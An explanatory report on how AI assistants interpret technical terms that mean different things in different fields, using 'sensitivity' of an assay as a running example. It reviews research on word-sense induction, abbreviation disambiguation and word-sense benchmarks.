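# How AI assistants should handle jargon that means different things in different fields

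## Overloaded terms and the choices open to an assistant

Many technical words mean different things in different fields. For example, "bias" means a voltage in electronics and a systematic error in statistics. An AI assistant that assumes the wrong meaning can give an answer that is true and well written but useless to the person who asked, or harmful if they act on it.

A user might ask an assistant, "How do I raise the sensitivity of my assay?" An assay is a laboratory test that detects or measures a substance in a sample, such as a virus protein in blood. The answer depends on what the user means by "sensitivity", which laboratory workers use in at least three ways.

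### Three meanings of sensitivity

In medical testing, sensitivity is the proportion of people with a condition who test positive, as defined in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The quickest way to raise it is to move the cut-off, the reading at which a result counts as positive. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) works through an example with 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies. The test divides the blood level of a prostate protein by the volume of the prostate. With the cut-off at 0.08, it caught 489 of the 499 men with significant cancer, or 98%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 raised sensitivity to 99.6%, but specificity, the share of men without significant cancer whom the test correctly clears, fell from 16% to 3%. That meant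 about eight more cancers found and roughly 200 more men flagged for a biopsy they did not need.

Even here, the advice to lower the cut-off has an exception. PCR tests copy genetic material in repeated cycles, and a sample with more of the target needs fewer cycles, so a result below the cut-off is positive. In *Improved performance of the artus Mycobacterium tuberculosis RG PCR kit*, a study of a tuberculosis test, raising the cut-off from 34 cycles to 41 increased sensitivity from 25.6% to about 50%.

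An analytical chemist measuring how much of a substance a sample contains may have no cut-off. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry's entry *sensitivity of a measuring system* defines sensitivity as the change in the instrument's reading divided by the change in the quantity it measures. This is the slope of the calibration curve, which plots signal against concentration for samples of known concentration. Raising it means changing the chemistry or the detector. *Halogen bonding and chalcogen bonding mediated sensing*, a paper on chemical sensors, describes raising sensitivity with either a probe that binds its target more strongly or one whose signal changes more when it binds.

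Many people also use "sensitivity" for the limit of detection, the smallest amount that a test can reliably tell apart from nothing. *Development and Validation of a Stability-Indicating HPTLC-Based Assay*, about measuring the drug in an ointment, lists only the detection limit and the smallest quantifiable amount under the heading "Sensitivity". In *I'm Sensitive about Sensitivity* (2022), an associate editor of the journal *ACS Sensors* complained that contributors regularly swap the two terms. The confusion comes partly from conflicting official definitions. According to *On the meaning of "sensitivity"* (1997), the clinical chemists' federation IFCC defined sensitivity by the detection limit, while IUPAC defined it by the slope of the calibration curve.

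The two are related, which makes them easier to confuse. *Advances in field-effect biosensors towards point-of-use* gives the usual formula:

$$c_L = \frac{3\sigma_B}{S}$$

Here $c_L$ is the detection limit, $S$ the slope, and $\sigma_B$ the standard deviation of the signal from blank samples, which contain none of the substance. A steeper slope lowers the detection limit only if the noise does not grow with it. Suppose an assay gives 2 units of signal per nanogram per millilitre, and the blanks have a standard deviation of 0.4. The detection limit is 3 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.6 nanograms per millilitre. Turning up the amplifier fivefold raises the slope to 10 and the noise to 2, so the assay is five times as sensitive by the slope definition, but its detection limit is still 0.6. *On the meaning of "sensitivity"* reports that many investigators assumed that maximising sensitivity in one sense maximises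 it in the other, and that this confusion led to wrong ideas about how to design immunoassays, which are assays that use antibodies.

The diagnostic cut-off appears nowhere in the formula. Moving it changes neither the slope nor the detection limit.

Adding an adjective to "sensitivity" narrows its meaning but can still leave it ambiguous. *Highly Sensitive and Specific SARS-CoV-2 Serological Assay*, on a COVID-19 antibody test, distinguishes "clinical sensitivity", "analytical sensitivity" and "limit of detection" in a single paragraph. But a user who writes "analytical sensitivity" could still mean either of two quantities. IUPAC lists the phrase as a synonym for the slope of the calibration curve, while *Statistical characterization of multiple-reaction monitoring mass spectrometry (MRM-MS) assays for quantitative proteomics* uses it for the slope divided by the standard deviation of the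 measurement.

### Why the answer gives no warning

One possible answer to the running example is to lower the cut-off and expect more false positives. Another is to use a probe that binds more tightly and gives a larger signal. Each is correct for one meaning of the word, and an expert in the matching field could approve it as written. Neither contains a wrong number or an odd phrase that a careful reader might catch.

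A chemist would probably notice that advice about cut-offs has nothing to do with a calibration curve, but a new technician repeating a supervisor's request for "more sensitivity" might not. The answer uses the same word, sounds competent and recommends something the technician can do that afternoon, so it gives the technician no reason to go back and ask what the supervisor meant.

The harm from a mix-up depends partly on its direction. A chemist who gets the advice about cut-offs gains nothing, but a diagnostics laboratory that gets the chemist's answer may still benefit. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* explains that a test with a high detection limit finds a smaller share of true cases. However, *Lateral Flow Assays for Pathogen Detection* cautions that a better detection limit does not necessarily improve sensitivity in patients, in part because blood and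 nasal swabs contain substances that interfere with the test.

### Senses, readings and four kinds of overloading

A *sense* is one of the distinct meanings a word can have. An *overloaded term* is a word or abbreviation with different senses in different fields. A *reading* is the sense that a particular person or model gives the term in a particular message. For example, the supervisor, the technician and the assistant may each have a different reading of "sensitivity" in the same conversation.

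"Sensitivity" has conflicting meanings in two or more specialist fields. Each field defines it precisely, and people in one can work for years without needing another's definition.

In other cases a specialist sense competes with an everyday one. Holding a heavy box still for ten minutes is hard work in the ordinary sense, but in physics it involves no work on the box. *Unsupervised Methods for Domain Specific Ambiguity Detection* (Lacerda Fontanella, Wartena and Friege) lists "work", "energy", "power" and "mass" among the words that cause difficulty for physics students. It also cites research on chemistry teaching which found that learners often struggle to separate the scientific meaning of a word from the one they already know. Patients have a similar difficulty with some medical phrases. Such terms are particularly easy to misread because readers don't notice that they are technical.

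An abbreviation can stand for several terms. "MS" means mass spectrometry to a protein chemist and multiple sclerosis to a neurologist. The surrounding words usually make the meaning clear, but an "MS assay" could be an assay that runs on a mass spectrometer or a blood test for multiple sclerosis.

Finally, a single document, organisation or community can give a term a *local meaning*. In the FDA's guidance, an "ambiguous" test result is anything other than a positive or a negative, including a result that is unavailable. The FDA also reserves "sensitivity", with rare exceptions, for tests that a company has compared with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. If the company used a lesser method for the comparison, the arithmetic is the same, but the FDA recommends, but does not require, that the company call the result "positive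 percent agreement". An assistant might not know this usage from general knowledge of medical statistics, so it needs the guidance itself when helping with a submission to the FDA.

### Wrong readings, factual errors and unfamiliar words

A wrong reading differs from a factual error. "Raising the cut-off of the prostate test will catch more cancers" is false, and anyone who knows the subject can say so without asking what the user wanted. "Lowering the cut-off will raise sensitivity" is true of that test in the diagnostic sense. It becomes a wrong answer only if the user meant the slope. Checking the assistant's sentences against a textbook will therefore catch the factual error and pass the wrong reading, because the fault lies between the answer and the user's intention. (An answer can of course have both faults.)

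Unfamiliar words cause a different problem from overloaded ones. A technician who meets "heteroscedasticity" for the first time knows to look it up, but "sensitivity" gives no sign that it needs checking. Researchers disagree about whether to separate the two problems. Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025), in *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, survey several classifications of ambiguity, one of which has a separate category for queries about unfamiliar things. They fold that category into ambiguity of word meaning, reasoning that an unknown word is open to interpretation until someone supplies context. That is reasonable for a system that has to process every query, but it suits human users less well, because only the unfamiliar word prompts them to look it up.

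### What an assistant can do

An assistant that receives the running example has roughly six options.

| Response | What the assistant does | A reply to "How do I raise the sensitivity of my assay?" |
|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | Adopts one reading without saying so | "Lower the cut-off at which a sample counts as positive." |
| Vague hedge | Expresses general doubt without naming the possible readings | "Lowering the cut-off often helps, but the right approach depends on your assay, so check with a specialist." |
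| Stated reading | Names the reading it adopts, so that the user can correct it | "Assuming you mean the share of true cases your test detects, lower the cut-off." |
| Branched answer | Gives a separate reply for each of several named readings | "To catch more true cases, lower the cut-off; to get a steeper calibration curve, use a probe with a stronger response; to detect smaller amounts, reduce the noise in your blanks." |
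| Clarifying question | Asks which reading the user intends | "Do you want to catch more true cases, get a bigger change in signal as concentration changes, or detect smaller amounts?" |
| Looking the term up | Searches the user's files or another source for the intended sense | "Your laboratory's protocol uses 'sensitivity' for the detection limit, so start by reducing the noise in your blanks." |

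The vague hedge and the stated reading both qualify the advice, but only the stated reading gives the technician a description to take back to the supervisor. The hedge still assumes the diagnostic sense, and its warning would fit almost any laboratory question, so the technician learns that something might be wrong but gets no help in finding out what. Scientists also tell one another which meaning they are using. *Halogen bonding and chalcogen bonding mediated sensing* notes in a footnote that "sensitivity" is ill-defined in the literature, gives the two competing definitions, and specifies which one it uses.

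Looking the term up is only as reliable as the source. IUPAC's terminology defines it as the slope, and the FDA's glossary defines it as the share of true cases, so an assistant that consults only one of them has in effect picked a field. The laboratory's own protocol is much better evidence of what the supervisor meant. After the lookup, the assistant still has to choose one of the other responses, and it can find the right definition and then answer without mentioning it.

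Tanjim and colleagues group existing methods into three policies and compare how much the user sees. In the first, the system rewrites the query to be more precise and answers the new version without the user knowing. They rate the risk as high if the rewriting is wrong. In this report's terms, this is a silent assumption unless the system displays the rewritten question. The second policy, a long answer covering every valid interpretation, gives the user some awareness at low risk. The third, a clarifying question, gives full awareness, and they rate it as having no risk. That rating seems too generous for overloaded terms. "Do you mean diagnostic or analytical sensitivity?" doesn't help a technician who has never heard of the distinction, and if the technician guesses wrong, the assistant will use the wrong meaning with the technician's apparent approval. The question in the table describes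 outcomes instead, which gives the technician a better chance of choosing correctly.

Developers have begun to specify how assistants should handle ambiguity. In the October version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and to try context, files and web searches before asking. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to correct itself if the user meant another one. Stopping to ask which Rochester counts as a violation. If a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, the assistant should ask which team or cover the possibilities, unless it already knows which team the user follows. In this case, guessing without any context is the violation. OpenAI does not explain the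 difference, but presumably one Rochester is much more likely to be meant than the other, while no Giants team is much more likely than the rest.

By that logic, an assistant should treat the assay question like the Giants question, unless earlier messages reveal the user's field. But a bad guess about the assay is harder for the user to recover from. A football fan who receives a list of baseball players sees the mistake immediately, while the technician who gets the wrong advice about sensitivity may act on it and change the cut-off.

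## How differences in meaning between fields are measured

The three meanings of "sensitivity" came from standards documents and journal articles, which someone had to find and compare by hand. Nobody could do that for every word a user might send. Researchers have instead tried to detect overloaded terms automatically, by comparing how people in different fields use the same word. The usual technique is word-sense induction, which finds a word's senses by grouping its uses, without a fixed list to start from. (Choosing among senses that a dictionary already lists is a separate task, word-sense disambiguation.)

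*Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) applied the technique to 12 million English abstracts of academic papers from 2000 to 2019. The abstracts cover 293 subfields, such as optoelectronics and dentistry. The researchers took roughly 50,000 papers from each subfield because medical papers would otherwise have far outnumbered the rest.

### Grouping the uses of a word

The study covers 4,407 common words that each appear in at least half of the journals and conferences in the collection. The researchers sampled 1,000 uses of each word and had a language model predict the five most likely substitutes for it in each sentence. The top substitute for "bias" is "charge" in optoelectronics and "skew" in statistics.

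They then built a network of the substitutes for each word, linking two substitutes whenever the model proposed both for the same use. For "bass", for example, the model often proposes two kinds of fish together, or two musical terms, but seldom a fish and a musical term. An algorithm divided the network into clusters with many links inside them and few between them, and each cluster that was large enough counted as a sense. Finally, the researchers assigned every remaining use of the word to the sense whose substitutes overlapped most with its own.

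### Scoring a sense's association with a field

The next step is to find out which senses belong to which fields. Lucy and colleagues used normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$S_f(t_i) = \frac{\log\left(P(t_i \mid f)\,/\,P(t_i)\right)}{-\log P(t_i, f)}$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th sense of the word $t$, and $f$ is a field. $P(t_i \mid f)$ is the share of all words in the field's abstracts that are uses of this sense. $P(t_i)$ is the same share across the whole collection, which includes 24 million Wikipedia paragraphs that the researchers added because the abstracts lean towards science and engineering. $P(t_i, f)$ is the chance that a word drawn at random from the whole collection is a use of this sense and comes from this field.

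The numerator measures how much more common the sense is in the field than overall. Dividing by the denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the sense and the field always occur together, 0 means the sense is as common in the field as overall, and −1 means the sense never occurs in the field.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000,000 words, of which 10,000 come from optoelectronics. "Bias" occurs in the voltage sense 100 times, 50 of them in optoelectronics. Then $P(t_i \mid f)$ is 50/10,000 = 0.005, $P(t_i)$ is 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001, and $P(t_i, f)$ is 50/1,000,000 = 0.00005. The sense is 50 times as common in optoelectronics as overall, and its score is

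$$\frac{\log 50}{-\log 0.00005} = \frac{3.91}{9.90} \approx 0.40$$

The same formula can score a whole word without separating its senses. Suppose "bias" occurs 1,000 times in all, mostly meaning a statistical error, and 60 of those uses are in optoelectronics. The word is then only six times as common there as overall, and its score falls to about 0.18, because the total now includes the statisticians' uses as well as the engineers'.

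A score of 0.40 is high in this example, where the score would be 0.5 even if all 100 voltage uses came from optoelectronics. Most scores in the real data fell between −0.5 and 0.5. Lucy and colleagues counted a sense as specific to a field if it scored above both 0.1 and the score for the whole word.

### What the scores pick out

"Bias" has distinct senses that score above 0.2 in at least four subfields. Besides "charge" and "skew", the top substitutes are "preference" in cognitive psychology and "error" in climatology. Lucy and colleagues also give these examples, which they chose by hand:

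| Word | First field (score) | Some likely substitutes | Second field (score) | Some likely substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kernel | Operating systems (0.321) | block, personal, ghost | Agronomy (0.272) | grain, palm, body |
| root | Dentistry (0.413) | crown, arch, tooth | Horticulture (0.330) | plant, tree, branch |
| power | Electrical engineering (0.329) | energy, electricity, load | Combinatorics (0.193) | value, order, term |

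The lists of substitutes only show which uses of a word resemble one another. They don't define the word: "ghost" does not mean "kernel" in any field. The method can therefore flag a difference that wouldn't mislead anyone. For example, chemists often write "the title compound" for the substance named in a paper's title, so "title" scores 0.264 in stereochemistry, the study of how atoms are arranged in space, even though the word has its ordinary meaning there.

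The opposite failure, merging distinct senses, is more worrying for the assay question. In "the sensor showed high sensitivity", words like "selectivity" and "precision" would fit in place of "sensitivity" whether the author meant the slope of the calibration curve or the limit of detection. The method would probably separate the diagnostic sense from these two, but it could easily treat the two as one.

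### Why counting rare words misses the problem

Many tools identify jargon by finding words that are rare in general English. This works for "mesoporous" in chemical engineering or "antidumping" in international trade, but overloaded terms are often common words. In pure mathematics, "power" as a whole word scores −0.016, meaning it is slightly less frequent there than elsewhere, so a frequency count would miss it. Its mathematical sense scores 0.186. In monetary economics, "liquid" scores 0.002 as a whole word, but 0.196 in the sense that describes assets that are easy to turn into cash.

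Counting rare words is also a misleading way to judge which fields are hard for outsiders. Lucy and colleagues found that the biological sciences have very distinctive vocabularies, while subfields of mathematics, technology, physics and economics often give common words special senses. The two kinds of distinctiveness were not significantly correlated across subfields. A tool that counts rare words would flag an immunology abstract as difficult but could miss the difficulty of a mathematics abstract.

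These field-specific senses may keep outsiders away. In 13 of 19 broad fields, abstracts with a larger share of them were cited by a narrower mix of subfields. This is only a correlation. Narrow topics might both need more field-specific senses and interest fewer outsiders.

The names that AI researchers give their methods show a similar pattern. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, studied 144,523 papers whose titles begin with a name and a colon. They sorted the papers into 200 topics and found 148 papers named "PRISM" across 92 of them. Names that are moderately common English words (one to 100 occurrences per million words) appeared on 12.4% of the named papers from 2026 but accounted for 89.4% of the pairs of papers on different topics that shared a name.

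### How far to trust the induced senses

Lucy and colleagues checked their results against Wiktionary, an online dictionary whose volunteers label some definitions with a field. For example, "ensemble" has separate definitions for fashion, music and machine learning. The researchers measured how many of 11,548 word-subfield pairs from Wiktionary scored above each possible cut-off. The area under the resulting curve was 0.0675 for senses and 0.0434 for whole words, so splitting words into senses recovered noticeably more of the known specialist uses.

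But this measures only recall, the share of known specialist uses that the method finds. The researchers did not measure precision, the share of the uses it reports that are real, because Wiktionary omits many specialist meanings and an apparent false alarm could be a gap in the dictionary. The clustering algorithm has a setting for how finely to divide a word, and moving it from the coarsest to the finest value they tried raised the area from 0.0550 to 0.0697. They acknowledge that finer division can also create spurious senses, which would not lower a score based only on recall.

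*Approaching terminological ambiguity in cross-disciplinary communication as a word sense induction task* (2019), an earlier pilot study, had the more practical aim of helping teams from different disciplines understand one another. It used texts from the disciplines involved in a bone tissue engineering project, where "matrix" might mean the material around cells or a grid of numbers. Its software grouped sentences by the words surrounding a term. The researchers tuned the software on hand-picked sentences containing "matrix" and "model", then tried it on random sentences with a larger set of terms, and concluded that it could sort sentences by meaning. However, they had told it which terms were ambiguous, whereas a real team would need the software to find them.

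Identifying a word's different senses automatically is still difficult. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, argue that the usual tests contain too many words with several senses. They built a test from ordinary English text with a natural mix of words, and scored each system on whether it grouped uses with the same sense and separated those with different senses. Assuming that every word has one sense scored 73.6 out of 100, and no system without access to a dictionary did better. The best earlier system scored 73.0, and one that clusters substitutes, as Lucy and colleagues did, scored 71.0. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 66.9 when given a word's uses and asked to group them. Two Llama models scored lower, and tended to stop following the task after about 300 examples. Today's models might do much better, but the study did not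 test them.

Adding information from Wiktionary helped. On a final set of unseen words, the best system with Wiktionary scored 76.0, slightly better than the 74.4 from assuming that each word has one sense, a rule that never finds an overloaded term.

I would be wrong to read this as a refutation of the comparison between fields.

The result casts more doubt on any single list of a word's senses than on the field-by-field scores. Lucy and colleagues sampled 1,000 uses of each word, and their formula does not raise the score of a spurious sense that is spread evenly across fields.

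### Ambiguous abbreviations

Abbreviations are easier to study because reference works list their expansions and it is usually clear whether an answer is right. They can also be very ambiguous. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) points out that "PE" in a clinical note can mean pulmonary edema, peripheral edema, pulmonary embolism or physical examination, among others.

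In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) tested models on 5,887 snippets from clinical notes, covering 59 abbreviations with 147 expansions. The best model they tested on these snippets, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, gave the right expansion 76% of the time. Some snippets make the task too easy by spelling out the term elsewhere, so the researchers also wrote 100 questions with minimal context. Llama answered 83% of those correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 96%.

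Accuracy is lower when an abbreviation has many more possible expansions. The GLADIS benchmark includes 3,149 test sentences from biomedical abstracts, and its abbreviations have about 200 candidate expansions on average. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) reports a best score of 65.7% on these sentences, from an open model with 26 billion parameters. Always choosing the most popular expansion scores 54.0%, according to *LELA* (2026), so using the context added only about 12 points. Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026, which would probably do better.

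Doctors find unfamiliar abbreviations hard too. *No BLT*, a review of acronyms in medical records, describes a study in which several groups of specialists read the same notes from five specialties. Oncologists interpreted 71.6% of the acronyms correctly and pediatricians 55.4%.

Average accuracy can hide errors that fall mainly on people who use a term in a less common sense. In the clinical notes used in *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts*, 45% of the abbreviations that annotators marked had two or more senses, but one sense usually dominated. "Pt" meant "patient" 89% of the time and "physical therapy" 4% of the time. A model that always chose "patient" would be 89% accurate on "Pt" but wrong every time the writer meant physical therapy.

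Mistakes like these can affect treatment. *PLACID* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) describes a case in which a clinician read "CA", meant as "cancer", as "cardiac arrest" and began inappropriate resuscitation. AI systems make similar errors. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, a model rewriting notes for patients changed psychotherapy to "physical therapy". It also changed "n3", an antidepressant's package size, to an instruction to take the drug three times a day.

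### How often users send ambiguous terms

None of these studies examined messages to AI assistants, so they cannot show how often users send an overloaded term without enough context to settle its meaning. The closest figures come from documents. They include the 45% for clinical abbreviations and the 19.5% of named AI papers that share a name with another paper in the collection Ning and colleagues studied.

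Figures from one kind of text are a poor guide to another. Jia and colleagues counted 10,766 uses of "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) in a set of hospital discharge notes. They estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a 4.5-terabyte collection of text for training language models, used it that way. Academic abstracts could be just as poor a guide to what people type to an assistant, and they would not show local meanings, such as a contract's own definition of a common word.

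To measure the rate directly, researchers would need to collect real messages and ask the senders what they meant. An annotator who sees only "How do I raise the sensitivity of my assay?" has to guess which meaning of "sensitivity" the sender intended, just as the assistant does.

A few words of context can help a lot, but they help less when the competing meanings come from the same area. When Ning and colleagues ran a keyword search using only a name that several papers shared, the intended paper ranked first among them 30.8% of the time. Adding three words from the paper's abstract raised this to 70.6%. When exactly two papers shared a name, the search with the added words succeeded 80.0% of the time if the papers were on different topics and 66.9% if they were on the same topic. Similarly, a user who mentions a fluorescent probe and a calibration curve has probably ruled out the diagnostic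 sense of "sensitivity", but the assistant still has to work out whether the user means the slope of the curve or the limit of detection.

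## How a model picks a meaning from context

To work out what "sensitivity" means in "How do I raise the sensitivity of my assay?", a reader can consider how often people use the word in each sense and which sense the rest of the message suggests. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines the two. A language model doesn't explicitly work through the formula, but the formula helps explain why a model might choose one sense and what would change its choice.

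### Weighing frequency against clues

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 messages about the sensitivity of an assay. In 900 of them, the user means the diagnostic sense, the share of true cases that the test detects. In the other 100, the user means one of the two analytical senses, the slope of the calibration curve or the limit of detection. In this invented example, an assistant with no other context should assume the diagnostic sense, and it will be right 90% of the time.

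Now suppose some users add, "My calibration curve looks flat." If 1% of the diagnostic users and 20% of the analytical users write this, the assistant will see the sentence in 9 diagnostic messages and 20 analytical ones. The probability that such a user means an analytical sense is therefore 20/29, or about 0.69. The same calculation in terms of odds is

$$\frac{P(\text{analytical} \mid \text{clue})}{P(\text{diagnostic} \mid \text{clue})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 20 \approx 2.2$$

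The first fraction is the prior, which depends only on how common each sense is. The 20 is the strength of the clue, meaning the clue is 20 times as likely under one sense as under the other. A clue has to be more than nine times as likely under the analytical senses to outweigh this prior. If it were only five times as likely, the assistant should still assume the diagnostic sense, but would be wrong for 36% of users who gave the clue.

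Knowing who the user is can also help the assistant pick the right meaning. Suppose the message doesn't mention a calibration curve, but the user said earlier that they are a chemist. If people who use the term in its analytical sense are 20 times as likely to be chemists as people who use it in its diagnostic sense, the arithmetic is the same and the answer is again 0.69. Equivalently, the assistant should start from how often chemists use each sense, which can be very different from how often people in general use it.

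If the user is a chemist and also mentions a calibration curve, the second clue adds less than it would alone, because chemists talk about calibration curves more than other people do, whatever they mean by "sensitivity". If chemists who mean an analytical sense are only three times as likely to mention the curve as other chemists, the probability that the user means an analytical sense is 0.87. Multiplying the odds by 20 for each clue would overstate it at 0.98.

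The 0.69 also covers two senses. If the slope and the detection limit are equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.34, against 0.31 for the diagnostic sense. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, give the usual rule for choosing among senses:

$$s^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{s_i \in S(w)} P(s_i \mid w, c)$$

Here $w$ is the word, $c$ is its context, $S(w)$ is the list of the word's senses, and $s^*$ is the sense with the highest probability. In this example the rule picks one of the analytical senses and is wrong about two times in three. It would return the same answer if that sense had a probability of 0.99, so a user who sees only the chosen sense can't tell a near-certainty from a three-way tie.

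### Earlier methods

Researchers worked on word-sense disambiguation for decades before language models, and many of their methods use only part of this calculation. The most-frequent-sense rule uses only the prior. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, found that always choosing the sense a dictionary ranks as most common was right 61.6% of the time on their test. Because the rule ignores context, an assistant that followed it would tell every chemist to lower the cut-off.

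Other methods use the clues. *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) describes early systems with hand-written rules, followed by algorithms such as Lesk (1986), which looks for the dictionary definition that shares the most words with the surrounding text. Some dictionaries also label senses by subject, so a program that recognises a text as chemistry can favour the senses with that label. Like knowing that the user is a chemist, this doesn't help to choose between two senses that both belong to chemistry, such as the slope and the detection limit.

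Another rule, "one sense per discourse", assumes that a word keeps the same meaning throughout a text, so one clear use shows what the unclear ones mean. This is reasonable for a news story but riskier for a chat in which a technician pastes part of a protocol that uses "sensitivity" to mean the detection limit, then asks a question using the word in the supervisor's sense.

Supervised systems learn from examples that people have labelled with the correct sense. Many trained on SemCor, a collection with 226,036 labelled words, and for years the best scores stayed between about 79% and 83%. Philippov and colleagues found that the labels were partly responsible for keeping scores down. They had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, and about 21% of the new labels differed from the originals. Retraining three older systems on the new labels, with nothing else changed, raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points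 on a standard test that people had labelled years earlier.

Accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points when the correct answer was one of the word's less common meanings, and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points when it was the most common one. The systems had apparently learned from the original labels to rely too heavily on the most common meaning. They behaved as if the prior in the assay example were higher than 0.9, so clues that should have changed their answers did not.

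### The lexEN benchmark

Philippov and colleagues used lexEN, their corrected version of an existing benchmark with 4,917 words in context. For each word, the system has to choose among the senses listed in WordNet, a large database of English word meanings.

Checking every label by hand would have been too expensive, so the researchers used models to find suspicious ones. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and the researchers flagged the 363 items where at least six of the eight answers differed from the existing label. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed these items independently. They didn't know the existing labels or the models' answers, but the software highlighted senses that earlier annotators or systems had identified as plausible, which may have influenced them.

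If at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, it became the label. If at least two said they couldn't answer, or all three chose different senses, the researchers removed the item. This process changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, leaving 4,861. For example, in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth," the old label took "study" to mean the activity of investigating. The lexicographers chose the written document, because the next sentence calls it "the report".

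GPT-5.5 had the best score, 95.6%. The table compares the three leading models on the whole test and on the hard items, which are the 307 flagged items that remained after the review.

| Model | All items | Hard items | Hard items, similar senses merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 87.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 64.8% | 86.6% |

The differences between the three are too small to rank them. The best of the older specialised systems scored 85.2%.

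Many apparent model errors were errors in the labels. The same answers from GPT-5.5 scored 85.4% against the benchmark's original labels, 91.8% against a set that other researchers corrected in 2022, and 95.6% against lexEN.

GPT-5.5 helped choose which labels to reconsider, so the corrections could favour it. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 3.3 points from the lexEN corrections, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8, so a bias towards GPT-5.5 in particular is unlikely. These results don't rule out mistakes that all the leading models share, because the lexicographers never reviewed a random sample of the items that GPT-5.5 had accepted.

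The prompt listed the most common sense first, so the researchers also tested whether the models were relying on the order of the options. Shuffling the list reduced the share of items on which the first option was correct from 61.6% to 25.2%, but the accuracy of five leading model configurations fell by only 0.23 points on average. The models were therefore not just picking the first option. They may still favour common senses, because shuffling doesn't remove what they learned about word frequency in training.

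### When experts disagree

Even with the full context, all three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 flagged items. For example, they disagreed about "evidence" in a news report's phrase "no evidence the jury was driven by passion". Two chose the everyday sense, a reason to believe something. The third chose the legal sense, the material presented at a trial, because the passage was about a court ruling.

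Many of these disagreements disappear if the benchmark merges similar senses. When Philippov and colleagues grouped WordNet's senses into broader ones, the lexicographers agreed unanimously on 63.1% of the flagged items instead of 35.5%. GPT-5.5's score on the whole test rose to 98.7%.

Merging senses can never lower a score, since it only turns some wrong answers into right ones. The researchers therefore compared their grouping with 1,000 random groupings of the same sizes. Random merging raised scores on the hard items by about 9 to 10 points, while their grouping raised them by 19 to 22, so it must combine many of the senses that people and models confuse. The grouping came from the researchers' own company, which makes a dictionary for language learners, but three public groupings also raised the average score on the hard items, from 66% to between 78% and 81%.

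Whether to merge two senses of a term depends on what the reader needs. A language learner can probably treat the two senses of "evidence" as one, but a lawyer may not be able to. A benchmark that merged the slope and the detection limit would give a model full marks for choosing either, even though the technician would need different advice for each.

### Why 95.6% does not carry over to chat

In lexEN, the model receives a numbered list of the word's senses, with definitions and often examples, and replies with a number. Philippov and colleagues describe their scores as an upper limit on what the models would achieve without the list. A chat message includes no such list, so an assistant has to recall that "sensitivity" can mean the slope before it can weigh that sense against the diagnostic one.

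Zhou and colleagues measured how much listing a word's senses helps on a different task, word-in-context. The model reads two sentences containing the same word and says whether the word has the same meaning in both. They tested six open models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, all well behind today's best. On 20 everyday words with clearly different senses, such as "bass" and "crane", listing the senses raised average accuracy from 78.5% to 84.9% when the models explained their reasoning. On a set with finer distinctions, it raised accuracy from 67.7% to 71.9% when the models answered without explaining their reasoning. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in the definitions, not just from knowing which distinctions count.

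The results also show how much these tests depend on how the dictionary divides words into senses. On the 20 everyday words, the models recognised at least 93.5% of the pairs with different meanings, but only 55.8% to 73.8% of the pairs with the same meaning, depending on the prompt. They often treated a small difference in use as a different sense. Human annotators re-examined 140 supposed errors from the finer set and judged the model correct in 76. The annotators had already read the model's explanations, which may have made them more sympathetic, but they clearly didn't regard the official labels as the only reasonable ones.

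A model that tends to split senses too finely on the word-in-context task won't necessarily notice an overloaded term in a user's question. The task tells the model which word to examine and gives it two uses to compare. A user who asks about an assay supplies only one use and doesn't point out that "sensitivity" has more than one meaning. A model could therefore do well on the task and still answer the user's question without considering a second sense.

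The amount of context also differs. The main lexEN prompt includes the sentence containing the target word, the five sentences before it and the one after it. When Philippov and colleagues tested two Gemma models, the extra sentences raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 0.9 points over the target sentence alone, presumably because most target sentences already contained enough clues. "How do I raise the sensitivity of my assay?" is also a complete sentence, but every clue in it fits all three senses, so even a perfect reader would have to rely on the prior.

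The benchmark also leaves out many cases like this. Every item has one correct answer, and the researchers removed the flagged items for which the lexicographers could not find one. That makes sense for comparing models, but the removed items are closer to the messages for which an assistant should ask a question or cover several meanings, and the benchmark gave models no option to do either.

Most of the test's vocabulary is general. The items that Philippov and colleagues discuss include "week", "call", "say" and "however". Even in a sentence about lung cancer patients, the word to disambiguate might be "however". Some technical senses are missing from WordNet. It has no sense of "input" for a box on a screen where the user types, so two lexicographers said they couldn't answer that item, and it was dropped from the test.

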